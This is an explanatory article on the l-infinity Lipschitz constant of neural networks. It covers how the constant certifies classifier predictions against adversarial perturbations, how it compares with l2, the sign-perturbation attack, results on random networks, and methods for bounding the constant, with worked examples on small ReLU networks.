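# The l-infinity Lipschitz constant as a measure of neural network robustness

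## What a Lipschitz constant measures and how it certifies a prediction

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. It is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series. For a neural network, the constant is a worst-case gain. If it equals 5, moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.05, from any starting point and in any direction. This bound covers every perturbation of that size, including untested ones, so the constant appeals to people who must guarantee how a network behaves under sensor noise or deliberate tampering.

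A network's Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures a change. The l-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single entry of the input, such as one pixel or sensor reading, and the constant defined using this norm is the network's l-infinity Lipschitz constant.

Interest in these constants grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them for deep image classifiers by searching for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every sample on every network they studied. With changes a viewer can hardly see, they got AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". Random noise strong enough to make handwritten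 digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while tailored changes with roughly a sixteenth of that standard deviation brought accuracy to zero. A test with random noise is therefore poor evidence about the worst case, and a failed attack rules out only the perturbations it tried.

### A small classifier

A ReLU classifier takes a vector of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. Every layer except the last then applies the ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative entries with zero. The last layer returns one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score (the arg max). Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities, but this doesn't change their order, so the analysis can use the scores directly.

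Here is a classifier small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
score A = 2h₁ + h₂  
score B = h₁ − h₂ + 1

At the input (1, 0.5), the hidden neurons take the values 1.5 and 0.5. The scores are 3.5 for A and 2 for B, so the network predicts A. The margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next, is 1.5. How far can the two inputs move before the network predicts B?

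### Norms and constants

Measuring distance requires a norm. For the vector (3, −4, 12), the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 19. The l2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 12.

The choice of norm determines which perturbations a limit allows. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observe that the smallest adversarial changes in l-infinity alter every feature slightly, while those in l1 are sparse and may alter only one. An l-infinity limit of ε lets every entry change by up to ε at once, so it suits perturbations that are small in each entry but affect most or all of them.

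With a norm chosen for the input and another for the output, a number L bounds the function f if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the change in a network's output is always at most L times the change in its input. Each change is measured with a norm, and the two norms can differ. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) define the constant for any pair of norms in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*. The certificate below uses the l-infinity norm for both, so the input change is the largest change to any entry and the output change is the largest change to any score.

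The constant is global if x and y range over all inputs, and local if they range over a small region around one input. The local constant is never larger than the global one, because it is a maximum over fewer pairs.

Computing either one exactly is hard for networks of realistic size, so in practice people use bounds. Dividing the change in output between two inputs by the distance between them gives a lower bound, as does measuring how steep the function is at a point. An upper bound requires a proof that no pair of inputs has a larger ratio. Only an upper bound can certify a prediction. Suppose the true constant is 4 and a long search finds nothing steeper than 3. A safe distance calculated from 3 would be a third too large, so there may be an adversarial example within it.

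The same caution applies to statistical estimates. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a robustness score computed by sampling gradients around an input and using extreme value theory to estimate the largest gradient norm. CLEVER scales to big networks and is useful for comparing them, but it estimates the safe distance without proving it.

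### The constant as the largest gradient

The l-infinity Lipschitz constant of a linear score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ is the l1 norm of its weights, |w₁| + … + |wₙ|. If each input may move by at most ε, the score increases most when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the increase is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Under an l2 limit of ε, the score increases most when the input moves along w, and the increase is ε times the l2 norm of w.

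A linear score's Lipschitz constant is the size of its weights in the norm dual to the one used on the input. The dual of l-infinity is l1, and l2 is its own dual, so a linear score with weights (3, −4, 12) has an l-infinity constant of 19 and an l2 constant of 13.

For a score that is not linear, the gradient (the vector of its slopes in each input) replaces w. Along the straight line from x to y, the score changes no faster than the dual norm of the gradient at each point, so the total change is at most the largest dual norm times the length of the line. Near the steepest point the score is almost linear, so some pairs of inputs come arbitrarily close to this limit. The l-infinity constant of a single score is therefore the largest l1 norm of its gradient, and the l2 constant is the largest l2 norm. The maximum over all inputs gives the global constant, and the maximum over a convex region,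 such as a ball around one input, gives the local constant.

ReLU networks have kinks, where a neuron's input is exactly zero and the gradient does not exist. At a kink, Jordan and Dimakis replace the gradient with the set of all weighted averages of the gradients at nearby smooth points. The norm of a weighted average is never larger than the largest norm among the gradients being averaged, so the Lipschitz constant can be found by taking the maximum gradient norm over smooth points alone. *LipBaB* (2021), which computes the constant exactly, also relies on this result.

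Software can still compute the wrong slope where a ReLU has a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals x and so has a slope of 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero. They prove that such errors can affect only a vanishingly small set of ReLU networks.

When a network outputs several scores, their gradients form the rows of a matrix called the Jacobian. Each score's l-infinity constant is the largest l1 norm of its row over all inputs, and the l-infinity norm of a change in the output is the largest change in any single score. The l-infinity constant of the whole network is therefore the largest row sum of absolute values in the Jacobian, over all inputs. When both norms are l2, the Jacobian's largest singular value replaces the largest row sum.

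A ReLU network is linear wherever the same neurons stay on, so the small classifier has just four Jacobians to check.

| Neurons on | Gradient of A | Gradient of B | Largest row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | (3, 1) | (0, 2) | 4 |
| h₁ only | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 4 |
| h₂ only | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 2 |
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Its global l-infinity constant is 4.

A large network has too many patterns to list this way, since n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ of them. Szegedy and colleagues used a cruder method, and were the first to use layer norms to explain why deep networks are fragile. A layer of weights enlarges a change in its input by at most the norm of its matrix, and a ReLU never enlarges it. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so the product of the layers' norms, called the layer-product bound, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

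Szegedy and colleagues worked in l2 and published an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight weight layers. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 793,000. They noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one rules them out.

The l-infinity operator norm of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The small classifier's layers have norms of 2 and 3, so their product gives an upper bound of 6 on the Lipschitz constant, whose true value is 4.

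### From the constant to a certificate

Suppose L is an upper bound on the l-infinity constant and the input moves by at most ε in the l-infinity norm. Then each score moves by at most Lε. In the worst case the winning score falls by Lε while its closest rival rises by Lε, so the gap between them shrinks by 2Lε. The prediction holds as long as

margin > 2Lε,

or equivalently, for every perturbation smaller than margin / (2L). This is a certificate: a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the prediction. Once L is known, it costs one run of the network. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021) give the same argument in one line in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, for networks whose constant is at most 1, where the certified radius is simply half the margin.

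When both norms are l2, the factor drops from 2 to √2. The l2 constant limits the length of the whole vector of score changes, so the more the winning score falls, the less the rival score can rise. If the two changes are a and b, then a² + b² is at most (Lε)², and their sum is greatest when they are equal, at √2·Lε. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove the l2 version in full in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The smaller factor does not make l2 certificates stronger, because L and ε mean different things in each norm.

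*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) misprints the l-infinity condition as a margin above Lε/2 instead of 2Lε, which would overstate the certified radius fourfold. A classifier with one input x and two scores, x and −x, shows the error. Here L = 1, and at x = 1 the margin is 2. The correct condition certifies changes smaller than 1, and the prediction does flip as soon as x drops below zero. The misprinted condition would certify any change smaller than 4. The example also shows that a certificate built from L and the margin alone cannot use a factor smaller than 2, because the certified radius here equals the distance to the flip.

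For the small classifier at (1, 0.5), the margin of 1.5 and the constant of 4 give a certified radius of 1.5/(2 × 4) = 0.1875. With the layer-product bound of 6, the radius is 1.5/(2 × 6) = 0.125.

### Bounding the difference of two scores

Both figures assume that A falls as fast as any score can while B rises just as fast, which may not be possible at the same time. The prediction depends on the difference between the winning score and each rival score, which Hein and Andriushchenko bound directly. The prediction then holds if, for each rival, the difference at the original input exceeds ε times that difference's Lipschitz constant.

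Bounding the difference directly is never worse than bounding the scores separately. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, and by the triangle inequality its l1 norm is at most the sum of the two l1 norms, which is at most 2L. The direct bound can be much better, because any term the two scores share cancels. Adding 100x₁ to both scores of the small classifier would change no prediction, but it would raise the network's l-infinity constant from 4 to 104 while leaving the constant of the difference unchanged. Hein and Andriushchenko show that for linear classifiers the direct bound equals the true distance to the nearest change of class.

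In the example, A minus B is h₁ + 2h₂ − 1. Its gradient is (3, −1) when both neurons are active, (1, 1) when only h₁ is active, and (2, −2) when only h₂ is active. The largest l1 norm of these gradients is 4, so the certified radius is 1.5/4 = 0.375, twice the earlier figure.

A version of the same idea that takes less computation needs only layer norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last layer, then multiply by the norm of the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. They use the l2 norm; for l-infinity perturbations, the row difference is measured in the l1 norm. Here the first layer contributes a factor of 2 and the row difference (1, 2) a factor of 3, so the bound is 6.

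| Method | Upper bound used | Certified l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, layer norms | 6 | 0.125 |
| Separate scores, exact constant | 4 | 0.1875 |
| Score difference, layer norms | 6 | 0.25 |
| Score difference, exact constant | 4 | 0.375 |

The nearest point where B ties is (0.5, 0.5), where both scores equal 2. It is at an l-infinity distance of 0.5, so even the best certificate in the table underestimates the true distance. This happens because a Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope but not how far that slope extends. Here, lowering x₁ while raising x₂ closes the gap fastest, but only for the first 0.25. At that point h₂ switches off, and moving further in the same direction does not close the gap any more.

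Local constants recover part of such losses. Hein and Andriushchenko point out that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat within each class and change sharply between classes, so its global constant would reflect only the sharp transitions. A local constant for a ball of radius R ignores transitions outside the ball, but its guarantee holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and the gap divided by the local constant. In their l2 experiments, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global bounds in the style of Szegedy and colleagues.

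Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to locate the source of the loss in a small image classifier trained without any robustness measures, again in l2. Their computed upper bound was about 40 times their estimate of the global constant. Replacing the global constant with a local one improved the certificate by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest adversarial change that an attack found was 1.82 times the size certified by the local constant. This breakdown is approximate because they estimated the true constants from the steepest gradients they found, but nearly all the loss in that network came from the upper bound.

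### Stable predictions and certified accuracy

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a large certified radius means that it makes the same mistake on every image within that radius. Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but if its margins are small, its certified radii are small too and it is easy to fool. Conversely, a network may be hard to fool even though nobody has a way to prove it.

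Researchers judge a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a certificate covers a stated perturbation size. Certified accuracy can understate the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and stable at that size, but not overstate it, since a certificate may be missing only because the bound is loose. Accuracy under attack can overstate the same share, because a stronger attack might succeed where the first one failed, so the true share lies between the two figures.

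Certified accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation size. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Zhang, Cai and colleagues reported in 2021 a certified accuracy of 93.09% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for l-infinity changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, they reached 35.42% for changes of up to 8/255, about a tenth of the limit used for MNIST.

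## Choosing between the l-infinity and l2 norms

Much of the work on the Lipschitz constants of networks has used the l2 norm. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* that a network with a small l2 constant may still react strongly to a widespread perturbation, which is a small change to most or all of the input's entries. Their paper is about implicit networks, which find their output by solving an equation instead of running through a fixed stack of layers, but the argument applies to any function with many inputs.

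If all d entries of an input change by ε, the l-infinity norm of the change is ε, while the l2 norm is ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4. Changing every entry by 8/255 is therefore a change of 0.031 in l-infinity and 1.74 in l2. *Robustness of Neural Networks via Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory* (Jafarpour, 2022) associates the l2 constant with a change in energy level and the l-infinity constant with a component-wise change. A change that is small in every pixel can have a large total energy, so the output of a network with an l2 constant of 1 can still change by up to 1.74 in l2.

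Jafarpour and colleagues also briefly mention a use unrelated to attacks, which is working back from deviations in the output to intervals for the input. They say the l-infinity constant gives more scalable bounds for this, but they don't go into detail. Suppose an engineer can tolerate an output deviation of δ and wants to know how accurate each of d sensors must be. With an l-infinity constant of L, every reading can be off by up to δ/L at the same time. With an l2 constant of K, the vector of errors can have length up to δ/K, so if every reading may be wrong at once, each can be off by only δ/(K√d). This interval narrows as the number of sensors grows, even if K stays the same.

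If the output of a network with l-infinity Lipschitz constant L has changed by δ, at least one input reading must have changed by δ/L or more. L gives no upper limit on how much the readings changed, because large input changes in some directions can leave the output unchanged.

### Two scores with the same l2 constant

Two linear scores on CIFAR-10 images can have the same l2 constant even though they weight the entries very differently. The first score is the value of one entry, x₁. The second is (x₁ + … + x₃₀₇₂)/√3072, which gives every entry the same weight of about 0.018. Both weight vectors have an l2 norm of 1, so both scores have an l2 constant of 1. The table also lists the l1 constant, which is the most a score can change per unit of l1 change in its input. For a linear score, this is the largest absolute weight.

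| | Score on one entry | Evenly spread score |
|---|---|---|
| l1 constant | 1 | 0.018 |
| l2 constant | 1 | 1 |
| l-infinity constant | 1 | 55.4 |
| Largest effect of changing every entry by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| Largest effect of changing one entry by 1 | 1 | 0.018 |

For the change of 8/255 in every entry, the l2 constant gives a bound of 1 × 1.74 = 1.74 for both scores. The bound is valid each time, but it is exact for the evenly spread score and 55 times too large for the other. An assessor who knows only the l2 constant cannot tell which case applies. The l-infinity constants give exact bounds of 1.74 for the evenly spread score and 0.031 for the other.

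The evenly spread score rises by 1.74 only if every entry moves in the direction that raises it. If each entry instead goes up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.031, so random noise is a weak test of robustness.

### The square-root-of-d inequality

The two scores are the extreme cases of a general rule. For any single score with d inputs,

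l2 constant ≤ l-infinity constant ≤ √d × l2 constant.

To prove it, take the gradient g of the score at any smooth point, and recall that the two constants are the largest l1 and l2 norms that g reaches. Squaring the l1 norm gives

(|g₁| + … + |g_d|)² = g₁² + … + g_d² + the sum of 2|gᵢ||gⱼ| over all pairs.

The squared l1 norm of g is its squared l2 norm plus a term 2|gᵢ||gⱼ| for each pair of entries. These terms are never negative, so the l1 norm is at least the l2 norm. Since (|gᵢ| − |gⱼ|)² is also never negative, each term is at most gᵢ² + gⱼ². Each entry belongs to d − 1 pairs, so the terms add up to at most (d − 1)(g₁² + … + g_d²), and the squared l1 norm is at most d times the squared l2 norm. Both inequalities hold at every input, so they also hold between the largest values of the two norms, even if the norms peak at different inputs.

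The proof also shows when the ratio of a gradient's l1 norm to its l2 norm reaches each bound. The norms are equal only if all the pair terms vanish, so that at most one entry is nonzero. The ratio is √d only if all the entries have the same absolute value. A gradient with k equal entries and zeros elsewhere has a ratio of √k, so the squared ratio is a rough count of how many entries the score depends on near a given input. A score that responds equally to every entry in a 5 × 5 patch of color pixels depends on 75 entries, and its l-infinity constant is about 8.7 times its l2 constant.

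For networks with several outputs, the upper half of the inequality still holds, and Jafarpour gives it in this form, with d as the input size. The lower half can fail. For example, a function that copies one input to 100 outputs has an l-infinity constant of 1, because no output moves further than the input, but an l2 constant of 10. Comparing the constants of single scores, or of score differences, avoids this problem.

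### Certificates from a converted l2 bound

By the inequality, dividing the radius of an l2 certificate by √d gives an l-infinity certificate. The inputs within l-infinity distance ε of an image form a box whose corners are at l2 distance ε√d from the image, so the box fits inside the l2 ball of radius r exactly when ε is at most r/√d.

Suppose that the winning score for a CIFAR-10 image leads a rival score by 0.5, and that the difference between them has an l2 constant of 1. The prediction is safe against this rival for l2 changes smaller than 0.5. Dividing by 55.4 gives an l-infinity radius of about 0.009, or 2.3/255. If a direct calculation puts the l-infinity constant of the same difference at 10, the radius becomes 0.5/10 = 0.05, or about 12.8/255. At a test size of 8/255, only the direct bound certifies the prediction against this rival.

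An l-infinity constant of 10 would be expected if the difference depended equally on about 100 entries. If it depended on only one entry, the constant would be 1 and the radius 127.5/255. If it depended equally on all 3,072, the direct calculation would give 2.3/255 again.

All this assumes that the direct l-infinity bound is tight. In practice both constants are computed upper bounds, and a loose l-infinity bound of 80 would be worse than the 55.4 obtained by converting the l2 bound. Both are valid, so an assessor who has both can use the smaller. Often only an l2 bound is available, and Jafarpour and colleagues converted one for a rival network in their CIFAR-10 comparison.

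Converting in the other direction also weakens the guarantee. The l2 constant is at most the l-infinity constant, so a bound of 10 on the l-infinity constant guarantees an l2 radius of at least 0.05. In the example, the radius computed directly from the l2 constant is 0.5, ten times as large.

### The sign perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a practical reason for measuring perturbations in the l-infinity norm. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything below 1/255 of the full range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a perturbation that changes every pixel value by less than this, and a limit on the l-infinity norm expresses exactly that condition.

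They then looked for the worst such change, which for a linear score with weights w is ε·sign(w). This same change determines the score's l-infinity constant. With n weights of average size m, it raises the score by εmn. Each entry changes imperceptibly, but the effects add up over thousands of entries. They concluded that adversarial examples don't require anything strange or highly nonlinear in a network, since a linear model with enough inputs also has them.

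For a network, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input takes the place of w. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and the perturbation is

ε · sign(gradient of the loss).

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method because it needs only one backward pass through the network. If the step is so short that the gradient stays the same, no other perturbation within the l-infinity limit raises the loss more, and the loss rises by ε times the l1 norm of its gradient. The l-infinity constant is the largest value of the l1 norm of the gradient of a score, rather than of the loss.

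The method is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original MNIST images to 99% after a sign perturbation with ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At the same ε, a maxout network, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

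Random noise of the same size was also a poor substitute for sign perturbations in training. A maxout network that they trained on images with a random change of +ε or −ε in every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of sign-perturbed digits. Training on sign perturbations reduced the error to 17.9%. They attribute the difference to the same cancellation, since the noise has zero mean and so often hardly changes the score.

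The gradient does change over a step of realistic size, so the first-order answer can be wrong. In the small classifier, for example, the sign perturbation at the input (1, 0.5) lowers x₁ and raises x₂. Once h₂ switches off, this stops reducing A's lead over B, which remains at 0.5 however large ε becomes. The sign perturbation therefore never changes the prediction, although lowering x₁ alone by 0.5 produces a tie.

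Recomputing the gradient between steps solves the problem in this case. Once h₂ is off, the gradient is (1, 1), so the next step lowers both inputs and reaches the tie at (0.5, 0.5). Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, also recomputes the gradient after each of many small steps, while staying within the limit.

The evidence on how well the first-order approximation describes real networks looks contradictory at first. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its sign-perturbed version. The two were on different linear pieces of the network, and the network was significantly more nonlinear in the sign direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. However, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial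 Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, compared first-order predictions with the measured effects of attacks and found a close match.

Both can be right, because a path may cross many boundaries between linear pieces while the slope along it changes little overall. A count of boundaries therefore doesn't measure the error in the predicted rise. An assessor can use the sign perturbation to prove a weakness with little computation.

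### The effect of input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the average weight size m shrinks as the number of inputs n grows, so the rise εmn grows more slowly than n. Standard initialization, which sets the random weights a network starts training with, gives a neuron with n inputs weights of typical size 1/√n, to keep the spread of its output the same for any n. The sum of n contributions of size 1/√n is √n, so the rise is proportional to √n. Going from 32 × 32 color images to 224 × 224 multiplies the number of inputs by 49, but multiplies the effect of a sign perturbation on such a neuron by only 7.

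Such a neuron has an l2 constant of about 1 for any number of inputs, but l2 attacks also become more damaging in proportion to √d if the l2 limit is scaled to the image size. A change of fixed size in every pixel has an l2 length proportional to √d, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the l2 limit grow at that rate. Comparing l2 constants across image sizes at one fixed l2 radius would miss the effect, because the same radius allows less change per pixel in larger images. An l-infinity limit needs no scaling because it allows the same change per pixel at every image size.

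Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the average l1 norm of the loss gradient grows as √d at initialization for almost all feedforward architectures in use at the time. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but penalizing large gradients more strongly weakened and eventually removed it. Because their quantity is an average over the data, it describes a network's typical vulnerability but does not certify its robustness.

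They attribute this growth to the classifiers rather than the images, since a higher resolution should make an image easier to classify. A simple case that supports them is to split every pixel into four identical copies and divide its weight equally among them. The score and its l-infinity constant stay the same, because four weights of w/4 have the same l1 norm as one weight of w. The l2 constant halves, even though a change of up to ε in every pixel can still move the score just as far. To stay equally robust as d grows, a network needs weights that shrink like 1/d, but standard initialization shrinks them only like 1/√d.

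### Random networks

For networks with random weights, theorems now give the size of both constants up to fixed factors. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, a paper revised in October 2026, study fully connected ReLU networks with d inputs, L hidden layers of N neurons each and a single output. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers, with variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the last, and all the biases are zero. If the network is wide enough, then with high probability

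- the l2 constant is between c and C times √d · √(1 + ln L),
- the l-infinity constant is between c and C times d · √(1 + ln L),

where c and C are positive numbers that don't depend on the network. Depth matters surprisingly little. Going from one hidden layer to 100 multiplies √(1 + ln L) by only about 2.4.

For these networks, the ratio of the two constants is within a fixed factor of √d, the maximum the inequality allows, so converting an l2 bound to l-infinity loses only a constant factor, regardless of the input dimension. The theorem does not give that factor, but the proof gives a rough idea of its size. At a fixed input, the gradient behaves like a vector of independent Gaussian entries, whose l1 norm is about 0.8√d times its l2 norm. With 3,072 input dimensions, that ratio is about 44 and the maximum is 55.4, so at a typical input the conversion overstates the gradient's l1 norm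 by about a quarter.

Dirksen and colleagues also show that, for both l2 and l-infinity, the steepest slope is not much larger than the slope at a typical input. At a fixed nonzero input, the gradient has an l2 norm of order √d and an l1 norm of order d, with high probability. The maximum over all inputs is larger only by the depth factor. The global constants of these networks are therefore large because the slope is large nearly everywhere, not just at a few inputs.

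The l1 norm of the gradient is of order d here but of order √d for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues because the weights are scaled differently. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues shrink the first layer's weights as the number of inputs grows, while the variance of 2/N used here depends only on the width. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so changing the scaling multiplies the l-infinity and l2 constants by the same factor. The constants themselves are therefore not comparable between papers, but the ratio of the l-infinity constant to the l2 constant is, and it is of order √d in both.

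It is unclear how far this result carries over to networks that people use, because the width N has to exceed a multiple of dL⁶(1 + ln L). For ten hidden layers, that expression is already more than three million times the number of inputs. The result is also weaker for networks with biases. The lower bounds hold for any biases, but for a fixed and well-behaved bias distribution the upper bounds contain √L + √(ln N) in place of √(1 + ln L), so they no longer match the lower bounds.

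Training is the larger gap, since these theorems do not cover weights that have changed to fit data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that gradient norms differ strikingly between training and test images, and they suggest that away from the training data a network's gradients may revert to being like those at initialization. If so, random networks are a fair guide to how trained networks behave on new inputs, but this is a conjecture based on experiments.

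An assessor can check a particular network instead of relying on the analogy. One backward pass per test image gives the gradient of a score difference, and the l1 norm of any such gradient is a lower bound on the l-infinity constant of that difference. Suppose the converted l2 bound is 55.4. If some test image has a gradient with an l1 norm of 45, a direct calculation cannot bring the global bound below 45, so it would gain little. If the largest l1 norm among thousands of images is 6, a direct calculation might give a much lower bound, but it might not, since other inputs may have steeper gradients.

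### Changes that suit the l1 or l2 norm

The l-infinity norm is a poor choice for changes confined to a few entries, such as dead pixels, a small sticker or one faulty sensor. If a single pixel value goes from 0 to 1, the evenly spread score moves by 0.018. The l1 bound gives exactly this figure, while the l2 bound is 1 and the l-infinity bound is 55.4, more than 3,000 times too large. The l-infinity bound is this large because it must also hold when all 3,072 entries change by 1.

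If at most k entries change, each by at most c, the change has an l1 norm of at most kc, an l2 norm of at most c√k and an l-infinity norm of at most c. Multiplying each by the matching Lipschitz constant gives three valid bounds, and the smallest is the most useful. For ten entries that may each change by 1, the evenly spread score has bounds of 0.18 in l1, 3.2 in l2 and 55.4 in l-infinity. For the score that depends on one entry, the bounds are 10, 3.2 and 1, because at most one of the ten changes affects it. The l1 bound is therefore not always the best, even for sparse changes. For a linear score, the exact worst case can be computed without norms, as c times the sum of the k largest absolute weights.

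In a nonlinear network, the l1 constant is the largest single entry that the gradient has at any input. It can be unrepresentative of most inputs, as the random networks of Dirksen and colleagues show. In these networks, the largest entry of the gradient at a fixed input is only of order √(ln d), but the l1 constant is of order √d · √(1 + ln L), as large as the l2 constant up to a fixed factor. With 3,072 inputs, √(ln d) is about 2.8 and √d is 55.4. The gradient therefore has a very large entry at some inputs, but not at most. For sparse changes to the input of such a network, a constant for the region around the actual input would be far more informative than the global one.

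The l2 norm fits when the limit applies to the total size of a change rather than to each part. For example, a radio jammer with limited power can concentrate its energy on a few samples of a signal or spread it over all of them. An l2 limit covers every way of dividing the energy. An l-infinity limit that covered them all would have to let every sample receive the full amount at once. With an l2 limit of 1.74, the evenly spread score can move by at most 1.74, but the l-infinity bound would be 1.74 × 55.4, or about 96. The l2 norm also stays the same when the coordinate axes rotate, which helps when the choice of axes is arbitrary, as with the three components of an acceleration.

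All three norms are hard to interpret when the inputs have different units, as when one entry is a temperature in degrees and another a pressure in pascals, and both have a limit of 0.5. Jafarpour and colleagues use a weighted l-infinity norm for the internal state of their networks, which divides each entry by its own positive scale ηᵢ before taking the largest absolute value. The same weighting works for input errors if ηᵢ is the tolerance of sensor i. A weighted norm of at most 1 then means that every sensor is within its tolerance, and the Lipschitz constant of a linear score with weights wᵢ becomes η₁|w₁| + … + η_d|w_d|. This is how far the score moves when every sensor errs by its full tolerance in the worst direction.

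## Bounding the l-infinity constant over all inputs

A certificate needs a proven upper bound on the l-infinity constant. The cheapest bound takes one pass over the weights and can be thousands of times too large. Tighter ones take minutes or hours, even for small networks. The function

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

is simple enough to try the main methods by hand. It is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Its gradient is (2, 0) when both neurons are on, (1, 1) when only the first is on, (1, −1) when only the second is on, and zero when neither is. Every nonzero gradient has an l1 norm of 2, so the exact l-infinity constant is 2.

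Methods for networks with a single output are also enough for classifiers, because the difference between two of a classifier's scores is itself a network with one output.

### The layer-product bound

The layer-product bound multiplies the l-infinity norms of the weight matrices. Each norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the matrix. The first layer of f has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The output layer has the single row (1, 1), so its norm is also 2. The bound is therefore 4, twice the exact constant.

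An input change of size 1 cannot move both hidden neurons by 2 at once, but the product is calculated as if it could. Moving the first neuron by 2 requires changing both inputs by 1 in the same direction, which leaves x₁ − x₂, and therefore the second neuron, unchanged. The same kind of overestimate can occur at every layer of a deep network, so the error multiplies with depth.

The product also uses the largest row sum in each layer for every neuron in that layer. Suppose one hidden neuron has a row sum of 10 but an output weight of only 0.01, while all the others have row sums of 1. The product multiplies the whole output layer by 10. A better bound comes from multiplying each neuron's row sum by the absolute value of its own output weight and adding the results. This bound is never larger than the product and takes about as much computation. For deeper networks, the equivalent is to replace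 every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together and take the largest row sum of the result. In f both hidden neurons have the same row sum, so this gives 4 again.

Converting an l2 bound does better here. The longest gradient of f is (2, 0), so the l2 constant is 2, and multiplying by √2 for the two inputs gives 2.83. The conversion allows for a gradient of length 2 spread evenly over both inputs, but f has no such gradient. Its evenly spread gradients have length √2, and its gradient of length 2 has only one nonzero entry.

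### The formal constant

Most of the tighter methods bound the same quantity, which *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) calls the formal global Lipschitz constant. A ReLU neuron has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. The formal constant is the largest l1 norm the gradient could have if each neuron's slope could be chosen independently.

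For one hidden layer, let wᵢ be the vector of incoming weights of neuron i, uᵢ its output weight and sᵢ its slope. The gradient is

s₁u₁w₁ + … + sₙuₙwₙ,

and the formal constant is the largest l1 norm of this sum when every sᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Intermediate slopes are allowed because smooth activation functions have them. They make no difference to the maximum, though. If all slopes but one are fixed, the norm is a convex function of the remaining slope, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. The formal constant is therefore the maximum over the 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The biases do not appear in it.

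The formal constant is never smaller than the true one, but it can be larger because some patterns may not occur at any input. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its true constant is 1. Each neuron contributes a slope of 1 when it is on, so the formal constant is 2, even though no input turns both neurons on.

With one hidden layer, the two constants are equal if the incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, because some input then produces any given combination of pre-activation values, and so every activation pattern occurs. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are independent, so both constants of f are 2. A network with 784 inputs and 16 hidden neurons will almost always meet this condition too. But the input that produces the worst pattern may look nothing like a digit, and a local constant can be smaller because it excludes such inputs.

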